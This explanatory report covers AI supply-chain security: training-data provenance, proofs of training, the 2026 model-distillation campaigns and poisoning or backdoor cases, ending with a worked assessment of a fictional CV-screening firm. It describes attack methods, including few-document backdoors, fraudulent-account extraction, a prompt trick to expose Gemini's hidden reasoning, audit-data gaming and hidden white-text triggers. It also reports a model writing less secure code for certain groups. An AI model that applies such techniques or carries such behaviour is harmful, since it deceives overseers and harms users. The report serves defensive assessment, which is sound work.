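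### What a provenance record can establish

A *provenance record* documents where data came from, when it was obtained and how it was changed. Suppose a researcher reports that a page on a careers site contained poisoned data between 3 March and 9 April. How much the base model's maker can find out depends on what it recorded.

| The maker recorded | The maker can establish |
|---|---|
| The page's address | It collected some version of the page |
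| The time of collection | It collected the page while the poison was there |
| A hash of the content | It collected exactly the poisoned version, if someone has kept a copy to compare |
| Every filter and change applied afterwards | That version survived cleaning and reached the training set |
| The order of training and the saved checkpoints | Which saved copy of the model is the last one from before the poison |

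ETSI recommends recording the address and the time but doesn't require either. Hashes would need little storage. At 32 bytes each, standard hashes for 10 billion documents would fit in 320 gigabytes. A complete history of training would need far more. A model with 10 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 20 gigabytes, so saving it after each of 100,000 training steps would take 2 million gigabytes. Banerjee and Aarne list this storage problem among those that still need research. They also recommend write-once storage and approval by several people for any change to a dataset, since an insider who can alter the data can probably alter its record too.

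A provenance record does not show that a page was harmless. If an attacker published a poisoned page two years ago and has not changed it since, its record will have a stable address, an accurate date and a hash that still matches.

A missing entry also does not prove that the model was never trained on the poisoned text. The log may be incomplete, or another site may have copied the text to a different address, with enough changes around it to produce a different hash.

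The screening firm's own records are more useful because the firm knows who sent each CV. If it learns that the staffing agency is dishonest, it can remove all 400 of the agency's CVs and retrain its model from the original base model, without working out which CVs were poisoned.

### The EU's public summary of training content

Article 53 of the AI Act requires the makers of general-purpose models, which include most base models, to publish a summary of their training content. This summary is the only account of the base model's data that the firm can count on getting without negotiation. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls the mandatory form a "common minimal baseline".

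According to the European Commission, the summary must list large public datasets, describe other sources and name the top 10% of the domains that the maker scraped. Smaller companies must name the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The images in LAION-400M came from about 5.6 million domains. A summary of a crawl that wide would name about 560,000 and leave out about 5 million, including many of the small, neglected sites that an attacker can buy cheaply. The summary does not identify which pages the maker collected from a listed domain or the hour it collected them. If a listed site hosts millions of users' pages, the firm can't tell whether the maker collected the one in the researcher's report.

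Makers can give even less detail about private data. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that they have to list datasets obtained from third parties, other than those licensed from rights holders, only if the datasets are publicly known. They can describe the rest "in a general manner". A company that modifies a model enough to become the maker of a new one reports only the data it added and refers readers to the original model's summary.

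These limits suit the summary's purpose, which is to help copyright holders and others exercise their legal rights without exposing trade secrets. The domain is enough for a newspaper that wants to know whether a company scraped its site, but tracing poisoned data also requires the page, the version and the time.

Makers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish, and may leave gaps where information is unavailable or too burdensome to retrieve. They must justify the gaps, and an assessor should read the justification closely, because the exception covers information the maker chose not to retrieve because of the expense, as well as information that cannot be recovered.

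Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched exhaustively for public summaries of training content and had found five by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the duty to publish these summaries, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

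### Checking a training history by re-running parts of it

Summaries and provenance records both depend on the maker's honesty. An independent checker could repeat the whole training run, but *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) explains that this is unworkable because it would cost as much as the original run and require the maker to reveal its data and parameters.

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) introduced a check that needs less computation, originally to settle who owns a model. During training, the maker saves checkpoints and records which examples it used between them. The verifier later picks a checkpoint, trains from it on the listed examples and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The two never match exactly, because hardware adds small random differences, so the verifier accepts anything close enough. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes using the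 same check to show that a developer trained on no other data. It adds that the first checkpoint must not come from a model already trained on private data, but the screening firm's first checkpoint does.

A false training history can pass verification. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) describes attacks by someone who can modify the training data, and *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) includes false histories that contain impossible training steps but still pass. An attacker can, for instance, invent examples that push the parameters in whatever direction the false history needs.

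Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, made such histories harder to invent. Their method, *proof-of-training-data*, has five steps:

1. The maker hashes every training example and combines the hashes, together with a random number, into a seed. The seed determines the model's initial parameters and the order of the examples. Changing one character in one example would give a completely different order.
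2. The maker trains the model and saves checkpoints.
3. The maker gives the verifier the data, the code and the checkpoints.
4. The verifier recomputes the seed and tests whether each checkpoint fits the data that supposedly came just before it.
5. If a stretch of training looks suspicious, the verifier re-runs it.

The test in step 4 relies on a habit of language models, which fit an example unusually well just after training on it. For an example d and a checkpoint W, the verifier calculates

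memorisation(d, W) = average loss on unseen examples − loss on d,

where loss measures how badly the model predicts the text. This should jump at the checkpoint that follows the example. If it doesn't, the maker probably trained on something else.

The main experiments trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on about 8.8 billion tokens, and the team tested the memorisation effect on models of up to 1 billion parameters. Sampling 1% of the data was enough to expose invented checkpoints and cases where the maker had left out as little as 5% of the data it claimed to have used in a stretch of training. These checks added 1.3% to the computation needed for training, not counting any re-runs.

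Secretly *added* data is harder to catch, because the verifier cannot test for examples it has never seen. When the team added 5% undisclosed computer code to one stretch of training, the memorisation test missed it, but the parameters had moved suspiciously far, and a re-run confirmed the discrepancy. A backdoor needs much less data. The 250 documents in the pretraining experiments would make up less than 0.1% of one stretch of this GPT-2 run. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet detect backdoors. It also does not apply to reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts, because nobody knows that data in advance.

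All these checks are meant to catch a maker who lies about the training data. An honest maker who unknowingly collected the poisoned careers page would disclose it with everything else and pass. The verifier would know that the page was in the training data, but would still have to notice that it was poisoned.

### Proving it without showing the data

Choi and colleagues' verifier sees everything, which few makers would allow. Cryptography offers an alternative that combines a *commitment* with a *zero-knowledge proof*. To make a commitment, the maker publishes a string of characters that reveals nothing about the data or the model but prevents the maker from swapping either one later. A zero-knowledge proof then convinces the verifier that a statement about the committed data and model is true without revealing anything else about them. In a proof of training, the statement is that running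 the agreed training procedure on the committed data produces the committed model.

The maker has to prove every calculation in every training step, so the computation required rises quickly. The table combines figures that Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected in *zkLLMPoT* with figures from *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), which handles a form of fine-tuning that needs less computation because it trains only a small set of parameters.

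| System | What it proves | Model | Time to prove | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkPoT | Training | Logistic model, 1,000 parameters | 10 minutes, after an hour for the commitment | 30 seconds |
| Confidential-DPproof | Training with differential privacy | Logistic model, 41,000 parameters | 100 hours | 100 hours, as the verifier takes part throughout |
| ZKAudit | Training | Image classifier, 3.5 million parameters | 5.5 minutes per step | 6 milliseconds |
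| Kaizen | Training | Image classifier, 10.1 million parameters | 15 minutes per step | 0.13 seconds |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | Light fine-tuning | Language model | 17 or 31 seconds per step | 0.18 seconds for the full run |
| zkLLMPoT | Results on chosen test text | Language models, 1.1 to 13 billion parameters | 41 to 131 seconds in total | Under half a second |

At Kaizen's speed, proving 10,000 training steps would take about 100 days for a model a thousand times smaller than many base models. Proving the same number of light fine-tuning steps, at 17 seconds each, would take about two days. The screening firm could plausibly do this for fine-tuning on its own CVs, but the proof would not cover how the base model was trained.

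zkLLMPoT, in the last row of the table, does not prove anything about training data. The maker commits to a finished model, the auditor chooses test text, and the maker proves how well the model predicts it. Liang and colleagues saved time by leaving training out of the proof. They estimated the total time by timing the main operations separately and adding up the results, instead of running one complete proof. They warn against reading such a certificate as a guarantee of provenance or safety. An assessor who receives a "proof of training" should therefore find out what it proves.

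### Valid proofs that certify the wrong thing

A mathematically sound proof can still be misleading. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (July 2026), Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues examined systems that use zero-knowledge proofs to certify a model's accuracy, fairness or privacy. They found that many prove a property only for one fixed set of audit data. If the model's maker knows that data in advance, it can choose training examples that make the model behave well on the audit and badly everywhere else. This attack succeeds even though the maker follows the training procedure and the cryptography works as designed. In one experiment, the certified accuracy was over 99%, but accuracy on fresh data of the same kind was below 30%.

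The main experiments used decision trees, with preliminary results for neural networks. Common statistical tests comparing the training data with the audit data did not detect the trick. The team reviewed nine published systems and found six at least partly vulnerable, some because their designers allowed the audit data to be public or did not specify when the model's maker would see it.

Privacy proofs failed for a different reason. Confidential-DPproof shows that the model's maker added the right amount of noise to limit the influence of any single record. But the maker can enter the same person's record many times, and each copy increases that person's influence without invalidating the proof. The proof therefore limits how much any one contributor can poison the model only if someone has checked for duplicates.

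The proposed repair, called *commit-sample-prove*, changes the order of events. The maker commits to the model first. The auditor then draws fresh test data, and the maker proves the result on that data. For accuracy, Luck and colleagues bound the chance of a wrong verdict by

2 · exp(−2nδ²),

where n is the number of test cases and δ is a margin for sampling error. Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most 5% and uses 10,000 cases with a margin of two percentage points. The model passes if its measured error is 7% or less. A model whose true error was above 9% would then have less than a 0.1% chance of passing. The auditor needs new cases for every audit, because the maker learns the old ones.

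Liang and colleagues use the same order in zkLLMPoT. It would give the screening firm good evidence about a supplier's accuracy claims, but not about backdoors, since a fresh random sample of CVs is as unlikely as an old one to contain an unknown trigger.

The repair does not work for proofs of training. An auditor can choose fresh test questions, but the maker has to choose the training data, and the proof shows only that the maker used it. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign their own record with a cryptographic key, so that the maker could prove that every record came from a different person. They leave open how to do this efficiently. If someone also checked who held the keys, signatures would stop the staffing agency from inventing 400 applicants, but a real applicant could still sign a CV that names the obscure certificate.

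## What has been observed in deployed systems

Companies that sell access to a model can see customers' queries, so they can sometimes catch extraction while it is happening. They can rarely do this with poisoning, because the attacker alters a web page or file that belongs to someone else. As a result, there are detailed public reports of extraction campaigns with millions of queries, but few demonstrated cases of outsiders changing a released model by poisoning its training data.

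### The disclosures of February 2026

Three American AI companies described attempts to copy their models within two weeks of each other.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (12 February 2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini. Gemini reasons in text before it answers, and Google usually shows users only a summary of that reasoning. The attackers tried to make Gemini output the full reasoning by telling it that the language of its thinking must match the user's. Google takes the wide variety of tasks in the prompts as a sign that the attackers wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning. It does not name the attackers, but says that extraction attempts in general came from companies and researchers around the world.

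On the same day, OpenAI sent a memo to a US House of Representatives committee on competition with China. According to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI said that accounts linked to employees of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had reached its models through third-party routers, which hide where a request comes from. OpenAI also said the employees had written code to collect answers automatically. It described networks of unauthorised resellers and said that distillation had continued and become more sophisticated despite its attempts to stop it.

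The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026). In it, Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it says the companies got access through proxy services that resell it.

| Accused company | Exchanges | What the questions sought | Evidence Anthropic cited |
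|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Written-out reasoning, grades for answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | Identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods, request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of tools and computers, and later Claude's reasoning | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
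| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools | Request metadata, infrastructure, timing that matched the company's public product plans |

DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest, but it included unusual requests for Claude to grade answers against a marking scheme. A developer can use these grades as rewards to train another model by trial and error. A surrogate trained this way could learn from Claude's judgement without imitating its writing, so a test that compares the wording of the two models' answers might miss the connection.

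Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

### How the companies recognised the campaigns

A single prompt from one of these campaigns can look like a request from an honest customer. In Anthropic's example, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Anthropic became suspicious when variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. It looks for high volume concentrated in a few areas, repetitive structure, and content that would be especially useful for training a model.

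The proxy services try to hide these patterns. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed extraction requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it with another.

Limits on individual accounts are also a weak defence against someone who can spread questions over thousands of them. The February figures, 16 million exchanges over 24,000 accounts, average about 670 per account. In June, Anthropic reported a larger campaign in a letter described by Reuters and republished by Euronext. The letter accused operators affiliated with Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, of holding more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 1,150 per account over 45 days, or 26 a day. If the screening firm capped each account at 500 CVs a day, the average account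 in that campaign would have used about a twentieth of its allowance, though some accounts were no doubt much busier.

An extractor may not need an account. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, points out that companies can buy other people's conversations with a model, and that this is much harder to stop than direct querying. A client of the screening firm could legitimately screen 20,000 applicants over a year and then sell the scored CVs to a rival, and the firm's logs would show only a normal client. Even direct querying can be hard to recognise if the questions look natural, as the laboratory tests of detectors showed.

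### Replies and doubts

DeepSeek and the Chinese embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to questions about OpenAI's memo, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters about the June letter either. The lack of an immediate response is not evidence for or against the accusations. The Chinese government has called such accusations "baseless", according to AI CERTs, a certification company, and by September it was threatening countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

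The figures all come from companies describing attacks on themselves. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) calls Google's publication a self-assessment that presents the company as both victim and hero. Anthropic used its report to argue for restrictions it already supported on exporting advanced chips to China. The figures may still be accurate, but outsiders can't count the exchanges themselves or check how Anthropic decided that an account was fraudulent. The best corroboration is Anthropic's statement that, in some cases, industry partners saw the same actors on their own platforms, but those partners probably have similar commercial interests.

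There is more doubt about how much the accused companies gained. Helen Toner, who leads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, told the US Senate in April that there was strong evidence that Chinese companies were distilling American models (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). But she said that distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some stages of training and can't copy a whole model. She thought it unlikely to be the main reason that Chinese companies could follow American ones so closely.

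The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a developer gains from copying another model's answers. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert explains that copied answers matter most when a developer trains a model to imitate good answers and reasoning, which takes on the order of a million prompts. By that standard, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would be a modest contribution and MiniMax's 13 million would be more than enough. However, a coding agent may need dozens of exchanges to finish one task, so 13 million exchanges could contain far fewer useful examples.

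Lambert also explains why some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude. A model trained to predict Claude's text learns phrases that appear often in it, including Claude's name. Outsiders can observe few other signs of copying in a released model. But people also post Claude's answers on the public web, so a model that calls itself Claude may have learned the name from those posts rather than from answers its developer obtained through fraudulent accounts.

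*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October report from the American policy organisation SCSP, compares the best American and Chinese models on an index of more than 50 benchmarks. The gap shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. SCSP cautions that these scores cannot separate progress due to distillation from progress due to Chinese engineering. Alibaba's alleged distillation campaign, the largest with a published count, took place after these measurements.

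Properly measuring how much a model gains from copied answers would require training it with and without them, and only the accused companies could do that for their own models. An informed guess in Interconnected, a newsletter on Chinese technology, is that losing access to distillation would temporarily set back the Chinese labs that rely on it, and that other labs don't need it.

### NSTM-4 and the September advisory

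The White House responded on 23 April 2026 with a memorandum, NSTM-4, signed by Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. As quoted in Newsday, it accuses foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distil American models. The memorandum does not name any companies (Defense One, 2026). In a separate post, Kratsios wrote that the campaigns used tens of thousands of proxies and *jailbreaking*, which means tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions.

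According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), Kratsios wrote in NSTM-4 that the copies do not match the full capabilities of the originals, but that their makers can sell similar products more cheaply. This is compatible with Toner's view.

The memorandum makes four commitments, which New Kerala quotes in full. The government will share information with American AI companies about attempted distillation, help them coordinate, develop best practices with them, and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. The last does not commit the government to punishing anyone. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the plan would worry Chinese AI companies. A bill that a House committee had advanced the day before would go further. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis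 to Deterrence*, it would require assessments of extraction attacks and a public list of those responsible, and would authorise sanctions against them.

In June, a presidential memorandum on the military use of AI also ordered that advanced models be protected from foreign theft, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. But later that month, Osmonbekov (2026) wrote in *Fortune* that export controls still did not cover unauthorised distillation at scale.

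On 8 September, three US agencies made a much stronger accusation in a joint advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI's *Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They say that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of these companies' AI development. Toner had told the Senate in April that distillation was probably not the primary factor.

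The advice on detection is the most useful part for an assessor. The agencies tell operators to look for accounts that use far more than their subscription suggests, new accounts that go straight to maximum use, and traffic on the scale of a large business. They also recommend comparing activity across model makers, cloud platforms and resellers, because one campaign may use all of them.

Another recommendation is to alter answers subtly when an operator suspects extraction. But the same advisory says the Chinese companies check the quality of the answers they collect to detect such defences, so an extractor may notice the altered answers before training on them. An honest customer whom the operator wrongly suspects may check the answers less carefully. At the screening firm, a recruiter could then reject a good applicant because the firm had deliberately altered the score.

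The evidence for the accusations is thinner. The agencies list the models and skills that DeepSeek and Moonshot each supposedly copied, but they don't say how many accounts were involved or how they identified the people behind them. The dates for DeepSeek are also inconsistent. The agencies say that between late 2024 and mid-2025 it distilled models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to train R1 and V3. But they also say R1 came out in early 2025, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 weren't released until August and September of that year. Later updates to DeepSeek's models might explain some of these entries, but those updates would fall outside the stated period.

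The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, so training on its answers doesn't require a fraudulent account. An assessor can use the advisory as a guide to what extraction traffic looks like and as evidence that three agencies take the threat seriously, but it is much weaker evidence about what any particular model learned.

### Poisoning attempts and effects on models

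To confirm that someone poisoned a model, an investigator needs evidence both that an attacker added or altered training data and that this changed the model. The clearest examples of poisoning are Microsoft's chatbot Tay and the Gmail spam filter, which both kept learning from outsiders' messages after release. For models trained on web data, investigators usually have only one of the two kinds of evidence.

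The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, is a suspected attempt at data poisoning. It publishes millions of articles a year but seems to have few human readers, and the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, suggested that the articles might be aimed at AI systems. In March 2025, NewsGuard, which rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims spread by the network in about a third of their answers to test questions.

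Some of those answers linked to the network's articles, which suggests that the chatbots found the articles through a web search and had not necessarily learned from them in training. A later study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* tested four chatbots with different questions and found that only 5% of answers repeated disinformation. Its researchers thought the main cause was a lack of reliable pages on obscure topics. Neither study compared a model trained on the Pravda articles with one trained without them, so neither showed that the network had changed a model's parameters.

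In 2023 the security company Mithril Security altered an open language model so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. The company then uploaded it to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, under a name that closely resembled the original maker's. The altered model did almost as well as the original on a standard benchmark. Mithril did this as a warning, and it edited the model's parameters directly instead of poisoning the training data.

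Real attackers have used Hugging Face to spread malicious code. In 2024 the security company JFrog reported about 100 models on the site that contained such code, some of which could give an attacker control of the computer that loaded the model. This code could compromise the screening firm's servers without changing which applicants the model prefers. A scan for malicious code would not find a backdoor in the parameters, so an assessor should not count a clean scan as evidence that the model's behaviour is safe.

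Artists have openly poisoned images to discourage companies from training on their work without permission. Researchers at the University of Chicago built a tool called Nightshade, which makes changes to an image that people barely notice but that teach a model a wrong association, such as connecting the word "dog" with pictures of cats. In their own experiments, fewer than 100 altered images were enough to corrupt a model's response to a chosen word. People downloaded the tool about 250,000 times in the first five days after its release in January 2024. The downloads show that many people were willing to poison training data, but neither the downloads nor the experiments show that altered images changed a commercial model, whose developer might have filtered them out or never collected them.

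A letter from the House Select Committee on China describes tests by the security company CrowdStrike, in which DeepSeek's R1 wrote less secure code when the prompt connected the user with certain groups, including Uyghurs and Falun Gong. This looks like a backdoor, but CrowdStrike could not determine the cause. Someone may have planted the behaviour, or it may be an accidental result of training the model to avoid politically sensitive subjects.

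The difference would matter less to a user who received insecure code. An assessor can report such behaviour and require the developer to fix it without first proving that anyone intended it.

### Why incident counts do not give a probability

The distillation reports are good evidence that attackers will use thousands of accounts and millions of queries, so a developer of a leading general-purpose model can no longer reasonably assume that an extractor will have only one account and 10,000 queries. The screening firm is a less obvious target, but Google warns that competitors could also try to copy specialised models, such as one tuned for financial analysis. The firm should include a rival in its threat model, even though these reports don't show how likely a rival is to try.

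The number of reported attacks depends on how many attacks happen and what share of them operators detect. If operators report four campaigns in a year, there were probably about five in total if they catch 80% of campaigns, or about 200 if they catch 2%. Nobody knows the real share, because undetected campaigns aren't recorded. The larger total that Anthropic reported in June could therefore reflect more extraction, better detection or both.

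Ecologists face a similar problem when counting animals and sometimes solve it by comparing two independent counts. Suppose one monitor finds 40 extraction campaigns, another finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second monitor found half of the first one's campaigns. If it finds half of all campaigns, its 30 finds imply a total of 60. Together the two monitors found 50 different campaigns, so this would suggest that they missed only ten.

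The calculation works only if the monitors miss campaigns independently. AI companies look for many of the same signals, such as repetitive questions and coordinated accounts, so they would probably all miss a patient extractor who varied the questions. The true total could then be far above 60. Someone who bought conversations from honest customers would not appear in either count.

For poisoning, the detection rate is probably much lower. Suppose assessors search 200 models for backdoors and find none. Let p be the share of models that contain one, and s the chance that the search finds a backdoor when it is there. If the models are independent and there are no false alarms, the chance of finding nothing is

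(1 − p·s)²⁰⁰.

Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper bound on p of about 0.015/s. The bound depends heavily on how good the search is:

| Chance that the search finds an existing backdoor | 95% upper bound on the share of models with a backdoor |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 15% |
| 1% | No useful limit |

The formula gives about 150% in the last row, so 200 clean results would be unsurprising even if every model had a backdoor. Lamerton and Roger's audits showed that a search could realistically be this weak when the trigger is unknown. Assessors can estimate s by planting backdoors themselves, but the estimate applies only to backdoors of the same kind.

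Even a complete count of past attacks would not tell the screening firm how likely it is to be attacked. The firm would also need to know how many similar systems had been exposed, and attackers don't choose their targets at random. They also adapt, as MiniMax apparently did within a day of a new Claude release. If the firm won a contract with a very large employer, its system would become more attractive to rivals and dishonest applicants, regardless of last year's records.

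An assessor should reject a risk register that rates poisoning as "unlikely" only because the firm has never recorded a case. The firm may never have looked, or its search may have been unable to find one. The firm should state what it monitored, for how long, and how often its monitoring detected attacks planted by testers. If it doesn't know this detection rate, it should record the likelihood of poisoning as unknown.

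## How lifecycle assessments are done, with one worked through

Organisations increasingly review the security of the AI systems they buy or build, but most surveys don't show whether these reviews covered poisoning or extraction. The most detailed published checklist for a recruitment system has 488 questions, and a firm that licenses its base model can fully answer only some of them.

### Surveys of practice

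According to the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 64% of organisations have a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% a year earlier. Of all the organisations surveyed, 40% review their tools periodically and 24% assess them only once.

DSIT and the Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), which covers UK businesses and charities between August and December 2025, found much less activity. Among businesses using, adopting or considering AI, 24% had practices for managing its security risks. Only 15% of all businesses reviewed the risks posed by their immediate suppliers, although 48% of large ones did.

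The samples explain much of the difference. The Forum surveyed 804 executives, academics and cybersecurity leaders in 92 countries, according to AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences*. The British sample represents businesses of all sizes, most of them very small, and its 24% includes firms that had not yet adopted AI. Both surveys asked about AI security in general, so a firm that checks whether its chatbot supplier encrypts customer data could truthfully answer yes.

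A more specific survey is older. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, questioned 271 people who worked with AI between April and July 2023. They asked what outsiders could reach, which shows how exposed the systems were but not how well anyone had assessed them:

- Nearly half (48.1%) fine-tuned models that came from someone else.
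- Most (71.6%) said outsiders had no access to their training data. But at least 42% of this group took some of that data from public sources, where an outsider could have altered it first.
- Outsiders could not query the model at all in 36.5% of cases, and could query it without limit in about 15.5%.

The screening firm would probably also say that outsiders can't access its training data, although applicants wrote every CV in it.

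Grosse and colleagues concluded that researchers often assumed that attackers had too much access. Of 32 papers on backdoors, 20 assumed that the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the training data, which was rarely possible in practice. This criticism was fair in 2023, but experimenters have since planted backdoors with a few hundred documents, so it is no longer reassuring that an attacker can alter only a small share of the data.

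Assessors may also lack the right training. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) cites research in which practitioners worried most about poisoning and model theft, and a study in which 24% of interviewees had not heard of any of the common attacks. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, found that concern about attacks was associated with a background in security but not with one in machine learning. They surveyed only 12 professionals, so this is weak evidence at most, but it suggests that the engineer who built the screening system may not be the best person to assess it alone.

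### What published assessments can show

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes *model cards*, documents published alongside a model, as the main way developers of large models report capabilities, limitations, safety evaluations and protective measures. An assessor at the screening firm would start with the card for the base model.

A model card may describe how often the model refuses dangerous requests and how the maker protects the parameters from theft. Neither is evidence about whether the model has a hidden trigger or can be copied by collecting its answers. If the card doesn't mention poisoning, the assessor should ask whether the maker searched and found nothing or never searched.

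The same applies to the public summary of an approved medical device or a government body's assessment of its own system. A paragraph on cybersecurity is evidence about poisoning or extraction only if it states the attack, the attacker's budget and the result. Even then, two suppliers' extraction results may not be comparable, because *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) found no shared threat model and no established best practice for evaluating such attacks.

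Industry participants interviewed for *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) said they could not assure their own clients that their AI was secure because their vendors had not given them that assurance.

### The 488 questions

Punzi and colleagues broke the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into 94 checklist items and wrote guiding questions for each. Compliance staff ask developers these questions, and the developers answer with evidence such as test results, design documents or logs to show that the system satisfies every item.

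The table paraphrases six of the questions about poisoning and separates what the screening firm could answer itself from what it would have to ask the base model's maker.

| Question | What the firm can answer | What only the maker can answer |
|---|---|---|
| How do you spot signs of poisoning in incoming data? | Which checks it runs on CVs, and how many planted CVs they catch | Which filters the maker ran on pretraining data, and what they missed |
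| How do you check the integrity of pre-trained components? | Whether the files match the published hashes | Whether anyone tampered with the model before the maker computed the hashes |
| How do you authenticate and log updates to pre-trained models? | Which version it runs, and who approved the change | What changed between versions, and why |
| Could you investigate a poisoning incident afterwards? | Who sent each CV, and which training runs used it | Whether a particular web page was in the pretraining data |
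| What residual risk do you accept, and how do you measure it? | How much harm a wrong decision could cause | What the maker knows about the likelihood of a backdoor |
| Which contract terms protect you against attacks on the third-party model? | What the contract says | What the maker would agree to add |

Because the system in the paper uses its base model unmodified, the data governance questions cover only test data. The screening firm would have to answer them for its 50,000 training records too. It should also add a question about extraction. The cybersecurity questions cover "confidentiality attacks", with leakage of training data as the example, so a provider could answer them all without trying to copy its own model.

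The firm can't rely on the law to get the information for the third column. Punzi and colleagues explain that the maker of a general-purpose model has to prepare detailed technical documentation for the EU's AI Office and national authorities, but has to give companies that build on the model only a high-level subset. Under the Act, the two companies are meant to cover the rest in a written agreement. The Act encourages the AI Office to recommend standard terms for such agreements, but the Office has not published any.

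The firm could propose its own terms. The maker might agree to tell customers about reported poisoning within a set number of days, search its records for a named page on request, announce every change to the model in advance, and keep old versions available. These terms would let the firm react if someone found that the model had been poisoned, but they would not show that it is clean.

Punzi and colleagues have not yet tested their questions with users. The answers could also fill hundreds of pages even if nobody had tested the system by attacking it, so an assessor should note which answers are based on a test and which describe an intention.

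### Design and data

The worked assessment below follows the screening firm from design to retirement. The firm and all its results are invented.

*A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) divides the life of such a system into 32 stages and assigns the requirements of three governance frameworks to them. Requirements to produce evidence, such as logs and reports, apply mostly to distribution and use. The decisions with the largest consequences, such as which data to train on, come earlier, where regulators see least. The researchers sorted the rules themselves and did not measure what companies do, but the result is a good reason to spend time on the early stages.

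At the design stage, the firm's evidence is a written threat model that lists the possible attackers (applicants, staffing agencies, recruiters, clients, rivals and the base model's maker) and what each could reach. The evidence relies on that list being complete, so it doesn't cover any attacker or route that nobody thought of.

The assessor also asks whether the firm needs to fine-tune at all. Using an unmodified base model would remove the risk from poisoned CVs, though not from poisoned pretraining data. In a trial, the unmodified model agrees with an expert panel on 76% of applicants and the fine-tuned one on 84%. The firm decides that the gain of eight percentage points is worth the added risk and records the decision.

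**Data.** The firm knows who sent each CV, and the largest contributor is the agency, which sent 400. The firm also picks 1,500 applicants at random, checks with schools or former employers that they exist, and finds that all of them do. It can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 0.2% of the 50,000 applicants, or about 100, are invented.

This does not justify a poison budget of 100, because an agency can edit the CVs of real people, who may never notice an added line. The firm therefore sets the budget at 400 CVs, the number its largest agency has supplied. This assumes that agencies don't work together.

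The number of labels an attacker could falsify needs a separate estimate. Twenty recruiters made the 50,000 decisions, and the busiest made 4,100 of them, about ten times the number of CVs the agency has. The firm has a second recruiter repeat 100 decisions from each colleague without seeing the original answers. They disagree on about 15%, which is unsurprising when people judge CVs. But if the busiest recruiter falsified 2% of their decisions, the check could not distinguish those 82 false labels from ordinary disagreement, so the assessor records this as a gap.

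Punzi and colleagues also ask about "white-fonting", in which an applicant hides text in a CV by making it white. The model reads this text but the recruiter can't see it, so it would be a convenient place for a trigger. The firm compares the text its software extracts with what is visible on the page and sets aside any CV where they differ.

### Training and testing

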